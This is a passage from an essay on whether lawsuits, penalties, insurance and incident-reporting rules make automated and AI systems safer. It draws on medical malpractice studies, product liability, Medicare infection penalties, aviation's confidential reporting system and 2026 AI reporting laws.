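If only one victim in 60 receives compensation, courts could in theory correct for this by making each award 60 times the loss. Economists usually justify punitive damages as this kind of correction. But the US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should normally stay below ten times the compensation.

Operators of automated systems probably escape liability most often because victims don't find out about the failure, though nobody seems to have counted. A job applicant whom a program ranked 300th usually hears only that the employer chose someone else. Even in medicine, where the injury may be obvious, patients sometimes sue just to learn whether anyone was negligent, according to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*.

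Lawsuits also depend on what the public can see. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied medical devices from 1999 to 2019, when the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device file some problem reports in an unpublished database. That database received 5.8 million reports. Makers with more problems in the public database were more likely to face mass litigation, but additional reports in the unpublished one made no difference.

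Proving the cause is difficult too, so the EU's new product liability rules let courts order disclosure and presume a defect in some cases. Many automated decisions cost each person too little to interest a lawyer. Group lawsuits can spread the expense, but the Supreme Court's TransUnion ruling excluded more than three-quarters of the people in that case. Michigan's MIDAS program made most of its false fraud accusations between 2013 and 2015, but the state didn't agree to a $20 million settlement until October 2022.

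Companies sometimes improve their products without the threat of damages. Palantir added checks to its targeting software after the strike that killed children in Minab, although the families have little chance of suing the US military or its contractors.

### Patients who cannot sue

Most of the field evidence on liability comes from medicine and predates the widespread use of AI. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used an unusual rule in the US military's health system. Active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice, but their families could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

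A simple comparison of soldiers treated on and off base might have reflected differences between the hospitals other than liability. Frakes and Gruber therefore checked whether families, who could sue in either place, showed the same gap. They also looked at soldiers whose base hospital had closed, which sent many of them to doctors they could sue.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) covers the records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Hospital care for patients who couldn't sue cost about 5% less and included 22% less diagnostic testing, but their death and readmission rates were no worse. Fear of lawsuits seems to have led doctors to order extra tests that did little measurable good. This is called defensive medicine, and a hospital would also be practising it if it made staff order another scan every time an AI system gave an "all clear".

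Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Soldiers are healthier than most patients. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may respond differently to the risk of a lawsuit. Counting deaths and readmissions also leaves out many smaller injuries.

Most other studies also found that more liability does not improve care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between death rates and the risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review had grouped subtle legal changes with other measures of risk, which may have hidden real effects. It added that doctors often understand the law poorly and don't respond to actual differences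 in their legal risk.

Many American states have capped damages for pain and suffering, and researchers have compared patients' outcomes before and after the caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed over 100 findings in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* and concluded that the caps generally did not harm patients. A hospital association funded their review, but Mello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

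The main evidence on the other side is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which linked caps to more preventable injuries in hospitals. An earlier draft compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and found increases of 10–15% in a broad range of reported injuries. The increases were gradual and the injuries were usually not fatal, so studies that counted deaths soon after a cap took effect could easily have missed them. But the measure relied on hospital billing records, and other changes in those five states may explain the increases.

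A cap is also a weak test of the theory. Doctors carry insurance, and their premiums don't usually depend on their own claims record, so a careless doctor rarely pays more than a careful one, whatever the size of the award. The standard of care the law requires may matter more than the size of awards. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that care improved where states began holding doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no decline after states capped damages. For AI, this suggests that a clear duty, such as reading the payslips before stopping payments, might improve safety more than larger awards for breaching a vague one.

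### Lawsuits over products

Viscusi, whose experiments found that mock jurors punished a company for analysing its risks, called the evidence on product liability mixed in his review *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012). Moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research, and very high costs with less. He found no significant difference in toxic accidents, accidental deaths or deaths from medical mishaps between American states that allowed punitive damages and those that didn't.

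Viscusi also thinks courts are too hard on new products. He asked state judges which of two drugs a company should sell. The old one was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was lower, at one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Even so, 57% of the judges chose the old drug, and they explained that companies get less blame for familiar dangers. Judges could react the same way to an AI system with a lower but less certain error rate than the people it replaces.

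He cites Rubin and Shepherd, who estimated that laws restricting lawsuits were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, between 1981 and 2000. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people may have taken more care when they could expect less compensation. One type of reform, which let courts take account of money the victim had received elsewhere, was associated with more deaths. States choose when to pass such laws, so other changes could explain part of the pattern.

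Galasso and Luo found evidence that medical device lawsuits both delay products and make them safer. They followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit over a type of device, it was about 40% less likely in any given year to apply to sell a new one of that type. The typical lawsuit lasted about seven years. Applications recovered around the second year after it ended, and applications for the company's other types of device did not fall.

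The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of death and injury, and those reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo could not calculate injury rates because they didn't know how many patients used each device. But companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, which fits the theory. Legal concerns may have caused some of the delay, since industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies worry about a redesign becoming evidence against the old product.

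### Charging hospitals for infections

Medicare's attempt to reduce hospital infections avoided the main weakness of lawsuits, because no patient had to sue. Medicare used to pay hospitals extra to treat patients who caught infections in their care. In October 2008, it stopped doing so for certain infections it considered preventable, including those from catheters in veins and the bladder.

*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) compared infection rates before and after the change at 398 hospitals or hospital groups and found no significant effect. Infections from catheters in veins were already falling as hospitals adopted checklists like Michigan's, and they kept falling at about the same pace.

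However, Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues, in *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, found that when the policy began, the odds of a hospital bill recording an infection from a catheter in a vein dropped by 25%, and the odds of it recording a urinary catheter infection dropped by 13%. They warn that this may reflect how hospitals coded their bills rather than what happened to patients. Lee and colleagues had used figures from hospitals' infection-control staff, which did not determine the payments.

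A hospital could still get paid if it recorded that the patient had arrived with the infection. Bastani, Goh and Bayati looked for signs of this in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* by comparing states with strict and lax rules on reporting errors. Hospitals in strict states should have been better at spotting infections that patients arrived with, and so should have reported more of them. The pattern in the claims instead suggested that hospitals in lax states were recording infections patients caught in the hospital as ones they had arrived with. They estimated that this was true of over 10,000 of the nearly 60,000 claims a year for infections reported as present on arrival, or 18.5%, which cost Medicare about $200 million.

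Bastani and colleagues leave open whether the hospitals mislabelled on purpose, since the staff who code bills may misread nurses' notes. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found frequent mislabelling, while federal inspectors who checked a few hundred records across the country found very little. A study of nearly 868,000 Medicare patients, summarised by OR Manager, linked the policy to fewer hospital-acquired conditions in some of the hospitals that relied more on Medicare. If Bastani and colleagues are right, though, a larger penalty could make matters worse, because it would increase the reward for mislabelling and fall hardest on honest hospitals.

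Operators of AI could also reduce their recorded failures without making fewer errors. A platform fined for each wrong removal could reject more appeals, and an insurer fined for each reversed denial could settle quietly before the patient appealed. A charge for each failure works best when someone other than the operator counts the failures.

### When suppliers walk away

Liability can also remove products that people need. In 1990, Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied a polymer used in the implants and had the money to pay. Makers of silicone for breast implants also faced lawsuits. Large suppliers earned little from implants of any kind, and many decided the business was not worth the risk.

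The effects spread to heart valves, pacemakers and other devices not involved in the failures. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants other than jaw and breast implants with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The fall was steeper for American companies than for foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This difference makes it less likely that the fall happened simply because patients had become wary of implants.

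In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not weigh this against the injuries that fewer or safer devices might have prevented.

They suggest that AI could be vulnerable in the same way, because large suppliers sell general-purpose technology to many small companies that might go bankrupt after an accident. The comparison is limited because DuPont could leave the implant market with little effect on its business, whereas AI models are the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could more easily forbid certain uses, such as diagnosing patients, than stop selling its models, and some of those uses might do more good than harm.

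### The nearest human

The threat of liability can also push blame onto whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what the system did. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control.

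In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

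Vasquez was at fault, and Uber also faced some consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family and suspended its tests. But punishing Vasquez could not repair the software, and accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Liability deters failures only if it falls on someone who can prevent the next one. If an operator can satisfy a court by naming the official who approved a flag in 20 seconds, it may keep that official mainly to take the blame.

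### Protecting people who report mistakes

One response to concealment is to promise people that they will not lose their job or licence for reporting a mistake. American aviation adopted this approach after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

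The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential reports of their own mistakes. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the information.

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record that she broke a rule. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports. They can reveal a confusing chart or procedure before it contributes to a death, but they can't establish an error rate because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

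The University of Michigan's health system applied a related idea to patients. In 2001, it began investigating injuries itself and telling patients what it found. It apologised and offered compensation if its care had been unreasonable, and otherwise explained why the care was reasonable and defended itself in court. In a 2010 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims from before and after the programme began.

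| Per 100,000 patient visits, monthly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims for compensation | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The health system's liability costs fell by more than half, and the typical claim ended in about 11 months instead of 16. Admitting mistakes did not bring the flood of lawsuits that hospitals often fear. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, so the programme may not account for all of the improvement. The study also counted claims rather than injuries, so it can't show that patients became safer.

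The Michigan approach would suit the benefits agency, which knows whose money it stopped and could look into each case. A chatbot developer would find it harder to apply, because it often can't tell who acted on a false answer. Aviation's approach would need more changes. Pilots know when they have made a mistake and may die from the next one, while an official who approves a wrong flag may never learn of the error. The FAA's promise also protects pilots from the regulator but not from private lawsuits, which many AI companies fear most.

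Lawmakers could keep incident reports out of court, as American law generally does with mandatory reports about medical devices. Keeping the reports secret as well would be riskier, because experience with the FDA's hidden database suggests that victims then stop suing. NASA can publish a pilot's report without revealing who wrote it, but removing a company's name from a report does little to hide its identity if only one company sells the product.

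### Reporting rules for AI

In 2026, laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover the largest models or the worst accidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These include a death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

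In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The AI Act contains a broader reporting duty for high-risk systems, with deadlines of 15 days for most serious incidents and ten days for a death. A breach of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so a wrongly stopped benefit might qualify. In practice, the broader duty will probably not take effect until December 2027, when the delayed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

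Older rules cover some products that contain AI. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and in 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

None of these rules gives companies the kind of promise the FAA gives pilots. When authorities set fines for high-risk systems under the AI Act, they will have to consider whether the company reported its own breach, but they won't have to reduce the fine if it did. California's law protects some employees who disclose dangers, and their disclosures may reveal incidents that a company would rather hide. Neither law would have required anyone in 2026 to report that a program had wrongly flagged a cleaner.

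### What insurers will cover

Insurance can turn a failure rate into a cost before anyone sues. Suppose a company's chatbot holds a million conversations a year, and one in 10,000 leads to a claim averaging $500. An insurer would expect to pay $50,000 a year and would charge somewhat more. If the company halved the failure rate, its premium should fall by about $25,000, and the company could compare that saving with the price of the improvement. This works only if the insurer can measure the failure rate and adjusts the premium to match, which malpractice insurers rarely do for individual doctors.

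Many insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

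Insurers' main worry is that many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100. The average is still $10 million a year, but a $1 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

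Other insurers have begun selling special cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Armilla tests each tool before insuring it. According to the *Financial Times*, one wrong answer would not trigger a payment, but a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. The policy treats the original 5% error rate as normal and the increase of 10 percentage points as a failure to meet a standard.

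A company with that policy would still have to pay for harm caused by errors within the original 5%, unless other insurance covered it. Having to pay its own claims gives a large company a good reason to make fewer mistakes, but a small one might go bankrupt, as Vitek did, and leave the people it had injured looking for someone else to sue.
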